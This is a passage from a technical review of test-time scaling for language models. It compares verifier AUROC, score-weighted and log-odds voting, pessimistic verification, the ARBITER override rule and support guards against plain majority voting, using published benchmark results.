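Researchers often summarise a verifier's accuracy as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect verifier has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The paper reports the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer separately.

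If an evaluator pools the solutions to all questions, many of these comparisons are between different questions. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, illustrate the problem with a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. Suppose the two types are equally common, and a confidence score gives every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. The score's AUROC is 0.95, but it is useless for choosing between answers to the same question because it rates them all equally.

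Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measured how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question. They had nine open models score their own solutions on four benchmarks, then used the scores to weight a vote. The table compares this within-question accuracy with calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last column shows how many fewer samples the weighted vote needed to match plain voting.

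| Confidence score | Calibration error | Within-question accuracy | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict, right or wrong | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the verdict "right" when it judges its own solution. Of the four scores, the stated verdict had the lowest calibration error but was the least useful for voting. Their ranking by within-question accuracy matched their ranking by usefulness for voting.

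The difference between pooled and within-question results is sometimes small. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a verifier for software repairs on SWE-bench Verified had an AUROC of 0.79 across all tasks and 0.75 within tasks. The pooled figure was higher partly because the verifier gave higher scores on tasks that the agent solved more often.

A high within-question AUROC doesn't guarantee a right choice. A pool with 14 right and ten wrong solutions has 140 pairs of one right and one wrong solution. If a verifier ranks one wrong solution above everything else and the other nine below all the right ones, it orders 126 of the 140 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.90, but returns a wrong answer.

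Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove how AUROC relates to selection on a single question. If each sample is right with probability π, choosing the higher-scoring of two samples is right with probability

π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC.

So for two samples, AUROC and π are enough to predict accuracy. As the pool grows, the result depends increasingly on the highest scores, which correspond to the start of the curve. Let s be the slope there, meaning how many times more often right solutions reach the very highest scores than wrong ones do. If the curve starts at zero, accuracy in very large pools approaches

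s·π / (s·π + 1 − π).

In the example with scores of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.95, only wrong solutions reach 0.95, so s is zero and accuracy falls towards zero as the pool grows. If the verifier also gives 0.95 to one in ten right solutions, its AUROC barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.981, and its accuracy with two samples stays at about 83%. But s rises to 0.10/0.02, or 5, and accuracy in large pools approaches 88%, which is still worse than the majority vote, whose accuracy approaches 100%.

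A better verifier might have no such turning point. Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy on a question can fall as the pool grows only if the curve is non-concave, meaning that solutions in some range of scores are less likely to be right than solutions in a lower range, as with the overrated solutions above.

They also prove that results with few samples generally cannot predict results with many. In their GSM8K test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the solutions while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored them. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy in small pools of samples but clearly different accuracy in larger ones. An evaluator who plans to select from 100 samples therefore needs to test the selector on pools of about that size.

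### Weak and reversed signals

Some scores are poor guides even before a selector takes the maximum. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) sampled Qwen3-1.7B 128 times on each of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and divided each pool into 16 groups of eight. Groups could pass voting weight to others with similar reasoning. The researchers tested several confidence measures, including P(True), for deciding how much weight a group should keep.

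The AUROC of P(True) was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The quarter of groups with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all groups. A selector that used this score to favor groups would therefore do worse than one that didn't use it. Reversing the score would not help much, since that would raise the AUROC only to 0.53.

Averaging P(True) over the eight samples in a group raised its AUROC to 0.61, and a measure of agreement among the samples reached 0.70. Both figures pool all the questions, so they may partly reflect which questions were easy. On one engineering question, the samples agreed more closely in groups that chose the wrong answer than in groups that chose the right one.

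Sakai and colleagues attribute the below-chance result to their model and setting. They sampled a small model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, and the same model then rated its own confident-sounding errors as correct. P(True) was the best of the four scores in Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, but it ordered only 62.3% of pairs correctly. That is far below the 95% accuracy a selector needed to break even on Cai and colleagues' 716 contested questions.

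Asking several judges may not fix a weak signal, because judges can make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote makes approvals less reliable when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

For example, suppose each judge accepts any right answer with probability 80%. Of the wrong answers, 30% are persuasive, and each judge accepts any of these with probability two-thirds. No judge accepts the rest. One judge then accepts 20% of wrong answers. The majority of a very large panel accepts nearly all right answers, but also nearly all of the persuasive wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 80% to 77%. Iyengar found that real judges met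 the condition for this kind of decline on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

### An accurate critic that interrupted agents

Vasudev and colleagues tested whether an accurate predictor of failure can prevent failures. Their critic interrupts agents mid-task instead of choosing among finished answers, so its errors can cause a kind of harm that a selector's errors cannot.

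Vasudev and colleagues built their critic from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at two benchmarks, with each step labeled by whether the attempt eventually succeeded. On 1,372 samples from tasks outside the training set, the critic's AUROC was 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The researchers tested both responses with and without a correction for overconfidence, which gave four variants. The system could interrupt each attempt up to three times.

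The table shows three agents' average success rates over repeated runs on 100 HotpotQA questions, 30 tasks from GAIA (a benchmark for general assistants), and 202 household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
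| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points even with the best variant. The critic raised success rates only on ALFWorld, where the agents usually failed anyway, and the largest gain there was 2.8 points (p = 0.014). Vasudev and colleagues treat this gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not its precise size, because their test could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more.

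Much of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. In all the degradations analysed, the agent was interrupted in the first two steps of a task that it would otherwise have solved almost immediately. In one case, Qwen-3-8B had correctly answered 1974 to a question about when a variety show began. After three interruptions, it searched at length and answered 2004. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA, the share of attempts with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because the agent ran out of steps.

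Better prediction would not have solved this problem. In a separate comparison, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotpotQA was 57% without interruptions, 51% with interruptions triggered by the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interruptions at random steps. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failures no better than the small one.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot test before deployment. They ran Qwen-3-8B with and without the critic on 50 ALFWorld tasks and estimated a failure rate of 89%, a recovery rate of 12% and a degradation rate of 56%. They predicted a gain because the failure rate was above the break-even rate of about 82%. These estimates imply an improvement of 4.7 points, but the best variant gained 2.8 points on the full benchmark.

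A pilot this small leaves considerable uncertainty. The agent failed about 45 of the 50 tasks in a run, so a recovery rate of 12% means about five recoveries. With only three recoveries, the break-even rate would have been about 89%, the same as the actual failure rate. Vasudev and colleagues also warn that rates from one type of task probably do not apply to another.

They conclude that a critic is often better used to choose among finished attempts than to interrupt attempts in progress, especially when the degradation rate is higher than the recovery rate. On HotpotQA, interrupting only the attempts that would otherwise fail would have added 4.0 to 7.7 points, while a perfect choice between two finished attempts would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points.

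However, those figures assume perfect selection, and their own critic fell far short of that in a small test. On the eight tasks where two Qwen-3-8B attempts had different outcomes, the critic chose the successful attempt only twice. Random choice would do that badly about 14% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the critic was worse than chance. But its AUROC for this agent was 0.98, the highest of the three. The test samples behind the AUROC came from only 21 tasks, so the critic could have scored well by recognising tasks that the agent usually fails, which would not help it choose between two attempts at the same task.

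The accounting and the pilot also apply to selectors, but the size of the losses does not, because a selector leaves the finished answers intact. The pilot is easier to run for a selector because an evaluator can store a set of pools and try several selectors on them without sampling the model again.

Intervening before an answer is final can also work well. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) trains a verifier to decide when a model should generate text again. On the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the method fixed 154 wrong answers and broke 20 right ones, raising accuracy from 68.7% to 78.8%. The recovery rate was about 37% and the degradation rate about 2%. At those rates, the method raises accuracy if the model is wrong on more than about 6% of problems, and here the model was wrong on 31%.

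## Adding the selector's evidence to the votes

A selector that relies only on its own scores ignores the vote counts, which are often better evidence. A more cautious selector keeps the majority answer unless its scores favor another answer strongly enough to outweigh that answer's deficit in votes. This requires putting votes and scores on a common scale.

### The log-odds rule

Log-odds provide such a scale. If one answer is four times as likely to be right as another, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds.

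Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, use this to derive the best way of combining votes with verifier scores under simple assumptions. A question has m possible answers, all equally plausible at first. Each sample gives the right answer with probability π and each particular wrong answer with probability (1 − π)/(m − 1). Samples are independent of each other, and so are their scores. Each solution should then add the following weight to its answer:

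weight = log [P(score | right) / P(score | wrong)] + log [π(m − 1) / (1 − π)].

The first term is the verifier's evidence, which depends on how much more often right solutions get this score than wrong ones do. The second term is the value of a vote, which is the same for every solution in the pool. The answer with the highest total is the most probable one, so a challenger should replace the majority answer if

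verifier's evidence for the challenger − verifier's evidence for the majority answer > deficit in votes × value of one vote.

In the ticket example, 38.40 has four fewer votes than 40, and the pool contains five different answers. If π is 0.4, each vote multiplies an answer's odds by 0.4 × 4/0.6, or 2.67. Four votes multiply them by 51, so the verifier's evidence must favour 38.40 by more than 51 to 1 to outweigh that lead. If π is 0.3, the requirement falls to 8.6 to 1. If π is 0.2, the right answer is no more common than any particular wrong one, so votes don't change the odds. Below 0.2, each vote for an answer lowers its odds.

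A selector should therefore defer less to the majority answer on hard questions, but it has to estimate how hard each question is. Kuang and colleagues estimated π for each question from the verifier's scores. With most of their verifiers, the average error was above 0.2, which is enough to eliminate a requirement of 51 to 1.

With only two possible answers, the value of a vote simplifies to log [π/(1 − π)]. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weight for independent voters with different known accuracies. A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, enough to outvote five voters who are each right 60% of the time, with weights of 0.41 each. But repeated samples from one model are all equally reliable, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that majority voting is optimal in that case, given its assumptions about how voters err. Improving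 on the vote therefore requires information that differs between solutions, such as a verifier's score.

Votes can also be weighted by the probability that the model assigned to each solution, but this is a poor substitute for the selector's evidence. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that this weighting often gave lower accuracy than plain voting for Qwen3 models. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from it with PaLM-540B.

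### Why raw vote counts are overconfident

The log-odds rule strengthens the presumption as the pool grows. Suppose the ticket pool doubles to 48 samples, with 22 votes for 40 and 14 for 38.40. With π at 0.4, the verifier's evidence would have to favour 38.40 by about 2,600 to 1 instead of 51 to 1. Yet the 11 new votes for 40 probably repeat the mistake behind the first 11, so they add little evidence about which answer is right.

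Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured how much repeated sampling adds. They sampled three small open models 32 times on GSM8K questions and calculated c, the correlation between the correctness of two samples across questions. The effective number of independent samples in a pool of K is

K / (1 + (K − 1)·c).

This is the same design-effect correction, applied to samples instead of benchmark results. For Qwen2.5-7B, c was about 0.59, so 32 samples were equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/c, or 1.71. The figures for 32 samples from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were 1.94 and 2.13.

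Ignoring the correlation leads to badly wrong predictions. Single samples from Qwen2.5-7B were right 79% of the time. If that chance were the same for every question, more than half of the 32 samples would be right on practically all of them, but this happened on only 81.9%. Mistral-7B's samples were right 43% of the time, and the same assumption gives 20.6%, compared with an actual figure of 42.4%. A statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others came within 1.5 percentage points of the actual figure for all three models.

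A selector shouldn't replace 32 votes with 1.67, because the formula describes an average over many questions. On any one question, the model draws its samples independently, so 32 samples give a much more precise estimate of how often it produces each answer than two would, though they can't show whether the most common answer is correct.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether such preferences explain why samples agree on wrong answers. They ran the same questions several times, estimated a model's preferences on each question from all but one run, and simulated independent votes with those preferences. For five open models, the simulated votes for wrong answers agreed about as strongly as the real ones. For GPT-4.1, the simulation accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and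 59–78% on AIME problems. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so the contrast may not reflect a difference between the models.

How much a large majority proves therefore depends on how the model spreads its errors. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if no single wrong answer ever has more than half of the total probability of being wrong, any answer the model gives more than half of the time must be right. If no wrong answer has more than a third of that probability, a share above one third is enough. But if all the errors can fall on one answer, as with a misleading question, no share below 100% proves that an answer is right. Finding out which case applies requires questions with known answers.

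Varying the prompts helps only a little. Yu and colleagues gave each of eight samples a different prompt template, such as algebra or estimation. This reduced the correlation for 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 16% on average across all 60. But it raised the effective number of samples by only 0.29 on average, and accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others.

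The same problem affects a selector's evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Asking a judge the same question ten times and adding up its verdicts would therefore greatly overstate the evidence for a challenger.

### Score-weighted voting

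The simplest way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to add up the verifier's scores for each answer. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which each solution adds a weight based on its score to its answer's total, and the answer with the highest total is selected. Majority voting is the special case in which every weight is one.

If each vote is weighted by its score, 38.40 beats 40 in the ticket pool when its average score is more than 11/7 (about 1.57) times the average for 40. An answer with one vote would need a score more than 11 times that average. This protects against the overrated solutions that make it risky to choose the single highest score. In the earlier example of a verifier that overrates one wrong solution in 50, the highest-scoring of 100 solutions is wrong more than half the time. With score-weighted voting, about 60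 right solutions contribute 0.80 each, for a total of 48. The 40 wrong ones contribute about 12.5 in total, so they lose even if they all give the same answer.

But raw scores can give the votes too much influence. Suppose the seven solutions for 38.40 all score 0.60 and the 11 for 40 all score 0.40. The totals are 4.2 and 4.4, so the majority answer wins even though the verifier scores each of its solutions as more likely wrong than right. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that even with a perfectly accurate scorer, score-weighted voting can keep choosing a worse answer however many samples it uses. This happens because a common answer with a middling score can outweigh a rare answer with a perfect one.

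Kuang and colleagues therefore let low scores count against an answer. Their best method converts each score to log-odds and subtracts the log-odds of a threshold, which they choose using questions with known answers. With a threshold of 0.50, a solution that scores 0.60 adds 0.41 and one that scores 0.40 subtracts 0.41. The totals become +2.8 for 38.40 and −4.5 for 40, so the challenger, 38.40, wins.

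They tested this with five models that wrote solutions and seven verifiers that scored the steps. The table gives results for three of the verifiers on competition problems from MATH, averaged over the five models, with 32 solutions per problem.

| Verifier | Majority answer | Highest score | Score-weighted vote | Calibrated log-odds vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
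| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

With the weakest verifier, choosing the highest-scoring answer scored 4.4 points lower than plain voting, while both weighted votes did slightly better than plain voting. With the strongest verifier, choosing the highest-scoring answer did better than the ordinary score-weighted vote, which suggests that the votes had too much influence in that case. The calibrated weighted vote did best in all three cases. Its thresholds came from 1,000 problems with known answers, but a single threshold is a compromise because the ideal weights varied widely between questions.

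Negative weights also have a drawback. If no sample had reached 38.40, a single solution scoring 0.55 would have beaten the 11 solutions that scored 0.40, because its total is positive and theirs is far below zero. The rule treats those 11 low scores as independent evidence, so if all 11 solutions contain the same step and the verifier misjudges it, the rule counts that error 11 times.

### Pessimistic scoring

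Another approach is to average the scores for each answer and subtract a penalty if the answer has few votes. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested a version called pessimistic verification. An answer with n of the N votes gets the score

average verifier score − α · ln N / (n + 1).

The constant α sets the balance between votes and scores. When α is zero, the answer with the highest average score wins, and as α grows very large, the rule becomes majority voting. Montgomery and colleagues used α = 0.5. The table shows the results of their formula for the ticket pool, assuming that scores run from 0 to 1.

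| Answer | Votes | Penalty | Lead in average score needed to beat 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 0.13 | – |
| 38.40 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 48 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 32 or 41.60 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The penalty works like a gradual support floor. The answer 38.40 can win with a small score advantage, but an answer with one vote can win only if the average score for 40 is below 0.34.

This penalty behaves very differently from the log-odds rule as the pool grows. With 22 votes for 40 and 14 for 38.40, the lead that 38.40 needs falls from 0.07 to 0.04. The penalty reflects the uncertainty in an average of a few scores, which shrinks as solutions are added. It is not based on treating an answer's popularity as evidence that it is right. In a very large pool, the penalty almost disappears for any answer with a substantial share of the votes, so the verifier's average score determines the choice.

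Montgomery and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to rank right solutions above wrong ones, then used it to choose among 32 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. LiveBench Math is a set of recent mathematics problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority answer | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
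| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Score-weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

On AIME 2025, choosing the highest-scoring solution was 5.8 points worse than the majority vote, while pessimistic verification, using the same solutions and scores, was 2.5 points better. The gap widened with more solutions, as the accuracy of the highest-scoring solution levelled off and then fell, while the two methods that combine scores with votes stayed ahead of the vote.

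But the gains over voting are small. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one extra correct answer on average. Montgomery and colleagues give margins of error of about half a point, but they calculated these by repeatedly redrawing 32 solutions from a larger stored set for the same problems. The margins therefore don't measure how much the gain would vary with new problems.

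The right value of α depends on the verifier. Montgomery and colleagues chose 0.5 using separate validation problems. They note that α was 0.1 for Heimdall, a stronger verifier that writes out its reasoning. This fits the log-odds rule, in which more reliable evidence can overcome a larger deficit in votes. *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, used a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of votes and reached 86.5% on AIME 2024 and 70.2% on AIME 2025. But its verifier had seven billion parameters, so the better results may have come from the verifier and not the penalty.

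### The ARBITER rule

Cai and colleagues use no trained verifier. The evidence in their main method, ARBITER-Δ, comes from asking the same model to solve the question again in different ways. The procedure compares only the majority answer and the runner-up:

1. The model writes 24 ordinary solutions. Let b₁ be the number of votes for the majority answer and b₂ the number for the runner-up.
2. The model describes in one sentence how the solutions behind each answer interpret the question.
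3. It writes about 24 *framed* solutions, in which it first states what the question asks for, which objects and units are involved, and how they relate. Of these, f₁ reach the majority answer and f₂ the runner-up.
4. It writes about four *guided* re-solves. Each prompt offers one of the interpretations from step 2 as a hypothesis and asks the model to test it by solving the question again. Of these, g₁ reach the majority answer and g₂ the runner-up.

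The method then calculates

Δ = log [(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f · log [(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g · log [(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)]

and returns the runner-up if Δ is above zero. Otherwise the majority answer stands.

Adding one to each count is a standard form of smoothing. Without it, a source with no votes for one of the answers would give an infinite logarithm and outweigh all the other sources. With smoothing, a 4-to-0 split among the guided re-solves counts as odds of 5 to 1. Smoothing also limits how much a source with few samples can contribute. Four guided re-solves can add at most log 5, or 1.609, while 24 framed solutions can add up to log 25, or 3.219.

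The reliability factors r_f and r_g reduce the influence of a source whose solutions often reach neither answer. Each factor is the share of its source's attempts that reach one of the two answers, counting unreadable outputs as attempts. If 12 of 24 framed solutions reach either answer, r_f is 0.5, which halves the framed term.

Unlike the log-odds rule for independent votes, this formula depends on the ratio of the votes, not their difference. A split of 18 to 4 gives the majority answer a head start of 19 to 5, or 3.8 to 1. Doubling the votes to 36 and 8 raises this only to 4.1 to 1. Cai and colleagues chose this form because all the samples come from one model and can share its mistakes. They do not treat Δ as a true probability. They also acknowledge that the rule can still count the same mistake more than once, because a misreading may affect all three sources.

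### Eighteen votes against four

Cai and colleagues work through a question on which the majority answer was wrong, setting both reliability factors to one for simplicity.

| Source | Majority answer | Runner-up | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solutions | 18 | 4 | log (5/19) = −1.335 |
| Framed solutions | 8 | 13 | log (14/9) = 0.442 |
| Guided re-solves | 0 | 4 | log (5/1) = 1.609 |
| Total | | | 0.716 |

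The total is above zero, so the method overrides the majority answer and chooses the runner-up, which is correct. The total corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of the runner-up.

Without the four guided re-solves, the total would be −0.893 and the majority answer would stand. It would also stand if three re-solves had reached the runner-up and one the majority answer, because the guided term would then be log (4/2), or 0.693, and the total would be −0.200.

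A simple count of all the solutions would also have kept the majority answer, by 26 votes to 21. The formula overrides that answer because it treats the guided re-solves as a separate source, so four of them outweigh a lead of 14 ordinary votes. The extra weight would be reasonable if the re-solves provided new information, but each guided prompt suggests an interpretation, so some of the agreement among the re-solves may reflect the suggestion.

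### Results on nine model-benchmark pairs

Cai and colleagues fixed the combination of framed and guided evidence before reporting the nine results tabulated earlier. Those results add up to 168 overrides, including 78 recoveries and 35 degradations. The net gain of 43 answers is about 0.7 percentage points, or 16% of what a perfect choice between the top two answers would have gained.

Llama-3.1-8B, which had the least accurate majority answers, accounted for 30 of the 43.

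Other combinations of evidence gave similar results for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Combining guided re-solves with the panel comparisons of two interpretations made 12 recoveries and 6 degradations, compared with 9 and 5 for the main method. A version with all three sources made 10 recoveries and 6 degradations. Apparently the same version without reliability factors made 14 recoveries and 12 degradations, so the factors may have prevented more degradations than recoveries. These differences of a few questions are too small to show which combination is best.

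### Replacing the votes or adding to them

In the earlier comparison on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, replacing the original votes with the guided re-solves produced six recoveries and 176 degradations. Adding guided and framed evidence to the original votes produced nine recoveries and five degradations.

Such an unreliable source can be used safely because the formula limits its influence. If the ordinary vote is 23 to 1, the majority answer starts with a lead of log(24/2), or 2.485. Four guided re-solves can contribute at most 1.609, so they can overturn the majority answer only if the vote is closer or the framed solutions also favour the runner-up.

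Replacement is sometimes less harmful. Replacing the votes with framed solutions in a single style had the same net gain as the additive rule, but it overrode the majority answer more than twice as often. If each degradation cancels two recoveries, the additive rule has a net loss of one recovery and this replacement has a net loss of seven.

Merging extra votes into the original count did not work well either. In an earlier experiment, Cai and colleagues generated more solutions for 593 GSM8K questions on which the samples disagreed. Adding these solutions to the vote produced three recoveries and ten degradations. So keeping the original votes is not enough, and how the new evidence is added may also matter. But the new solutions came from a different kind of prompt, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the formula.

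It is also unclear which source produces ARBITER's gains. The guided-only result excludes both the original votes and the framed solutions, so it does not show what guided re-solves alone add to the vote. A direct test would add each source separately to the same ordinary votes.

### The cost of the extra evidence

ARBITER generates about 52 solutions per question, compared with 24 for the vote it is meant to improve, and also describes the competing interpretations. A run on GSM8K typically took eight to 12 hours or more on high-end graphics processors. An operator could save some of this computation by skipping questions on which all 24 ordinary solutions agree, since they have no challenger.

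A fair test would give plain voting the same amount of computation. The closest comparison used 56 ordinary samples on GSM8K, and the extra samples did not improve the vote for any of the three models. ARBITER's gains on that benchmark are therefore unlikely to come simply from drawing more samples. But Cai and colleagues did not run the same check on the other two benchmarks, which account for 24 of the 43 extra right answers. They also note that the check does not match the computation exactly, and they do not claim that ARBITER beats voting with equal computation.

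A small trained verifier takes far less computation to run. Montgomery and colleagues' verifier reads each solution once and outputs a single number, so scoring 32 solutions took only 2% of the computation needed to write them. Checking the same solutions once with Heimdall, which writes out its reasoning, took over 50% more computation than writing them. On AIME 2025, Heimdall became the better choice only with large computation budgets, when extra solutions no longer helped much. However, Montgomery and colleagues trained their verifier on more than 11,000 problems with graded solutions, while ARBITER needs no known answers.

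## Support floors and margin gates

Under the additive rules, strong enough evidence can overcome almost any deficit in votes. A hard support guard instead blocks some overrides however confident the selector is. This reduces the number of mistakes, but the remaining overrides may still lose more correct answers than they recover.

### Three guards on one pool

In a pool of N samples, the majority answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. A support floor of α requires a challenger to have at least αN votes, and a margin gate at t allows an override only when (v₁ − v₂)/N is at most t. A third guard, the *top-k restriction*, limits the choice to the k answers with the most votes, including the majority answer.

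The table shows a 20% floor, a 20% gate and a top-three restriction applied to the ticket pool, where the majority answer, 40, has 11 of the 24 votes.

| Challenger | Votes | Floor of 20% | Gate at 20% | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.40 | 7 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 48 | 4 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| 32 | 1 | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| 41.60 | 1 | blocked | allowed | blocked |

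A support floor tests each challenger separately, while a margin gate allows or blocks overrides for the whole question. The margin here is 17%, so the gate allows an override, and even an answer with one vote can win. A top-k restriction depends only on rank, so a top-2 restriction would still admit the answer with one vote if the vote had been 23 to 1.

A support floor also limits the margin at which an override can occur. If a challenger has at least a share α of the votes, the majority answer has at most 1 − α, so the margin is at most 1 − 2α. A floor of 20% therefore blocks every override when the margin is above 60%. A margin gate does not imply a floor, because a vote can be close when every answer has few votes.

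The effect of a support floor also depends on whether it is applied before or after the verifier chooses. Suppose the majority answer is 40, the correct answer is 38.40 and a rare wrong answer is 41.60, and the verifier gives them average scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the floor removes rare answers first, the verifier picks 38.40, which is a recovery. If the verifier chooses first, it picks 41.60, the floor rejects that choice and the answer stays 40. A margin gate gives the same result in either order.

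### Two conditions for a useful guard

A guard that works as a veto divides the selector's overrides into those it permits and those it blocks. Let R and D be the numbers of recoveries and degradations in each group. Then

net gain without the guard = (R_permitted − D_permitted) + (R_blocked − D_blocked)

net gain with the guard = R_permitted − D_permitted.

The guard changes the selector's net gain by D_blocked − R_blocked, the degradations it blocks minus the recoveries it blocks. It therefore improves on the unguarded selector exactly when it blocks more degradations than recoveries. Always keeping the majority answer has a net gain of zero, so the guarded selector beats the majority exactly when the overrides it permits produce more recoveries than degradations. Either condition can hold without the other.

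The same proof covers any rule that blocks overrides, including a threshold on the selector's own confidence. He and colleagues set such a threshold to preserve at least 95% of correct majority answers. If a degradation counts c times as much as a recovery, each D becomes c·D. If a guard filters answers before the selector chooses, the selector may switch to a different challenger instead of returning to the majority answer, so the guarded total must also include the net gain from those switches.

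A guard can often beat the unguarded selector simply by blocking overrides. Suppose a selector has a net loss of 40 answers relative to the majority vote. A guard that blocks three quarters of its overrides at random reduces the expected loss to ten, even though it has no information about which overrides are good. Blocking every override would reduce the loss to zero, but that only matches the majority vote. To beat the majority vote, a guard has to leave a set of overrides in which recoveries outnumber degradations.

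### Fewer overrides without better ones

Cai and colleagues recorded two experiments that show the difference, apparently both with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. In one, the model judged summaries of the competing answer groups without a support guard. In the other, a related tournament, it compared the groups in pairs, using a card describing the principle behind each answer.

| Method | Overrides | Recoveries | Degradations | Wrong to wrong | Net gain | Override precision |
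|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a support guard | 42 | 7 | 29 | 6 | −22 | 17% |
| Pairwise tournament | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 | −5 | 10% |

The tournament did much less harm than the judge, but it made only 10 overrides, compared with the judge's 42. Keeping ten of the judge's overrides at random would give an expected net gain of −22 × 10/42, or −5.2, and the tournament did no better than that. Its override precision was lower than the judge's, but with only one recovery in ten overrides, the true precision could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

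It is unclear how much of the difference, if any, comes from a guard. Cai and colleagues label the first result "without support guard" but do not define the guard, so it could have been a floor, a gate or something else. The two methods also gave the model different material to judge. The tournament covered 217 questions with at least two "stable" answer groups, and "stable" may itself imply a minimum number of votes. Cai and colleagues do not say how many questions the other method covered. A clean comparison would apply a defined guard to the same judge's 42 overrides.

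In another experiment with a similar outcome, the model reviewed questions and proposed replacement answers. Accepting every replacement that differed from the majority answer led to 173 overrides, with four recoveries and 150 degradations. A stricter rule that required majority agreement made seven overrides, with no recoveries and five degradations. The net loss fell from 146 answers to five, but the remaining overrides were no better than before.

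### What the vote margin reveals

Vote margins carry information about where overrides are dangerous. Cai and colleagues compared the two kinds of question among the 716 contested ones from GSM8K.

| | Switch would be a recovery | Switch would be a degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 36 | 680 |
| Median vote margin | 0.333 | 0.917 |
| Median votes for the runner-up | 6 | 1 |
| Median challenge probability from the graph neural network | 0.498 | 0.506 |

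In a pool of 24, a margin of 0.333 is eight votes and a margin of 0.917 is 22, as in a 23-to-1 split. The vote counts separate the two groups of questions far better than the graph neural network's score does. That score was slightly higher for the questions on which the network should have kept the majority answer.

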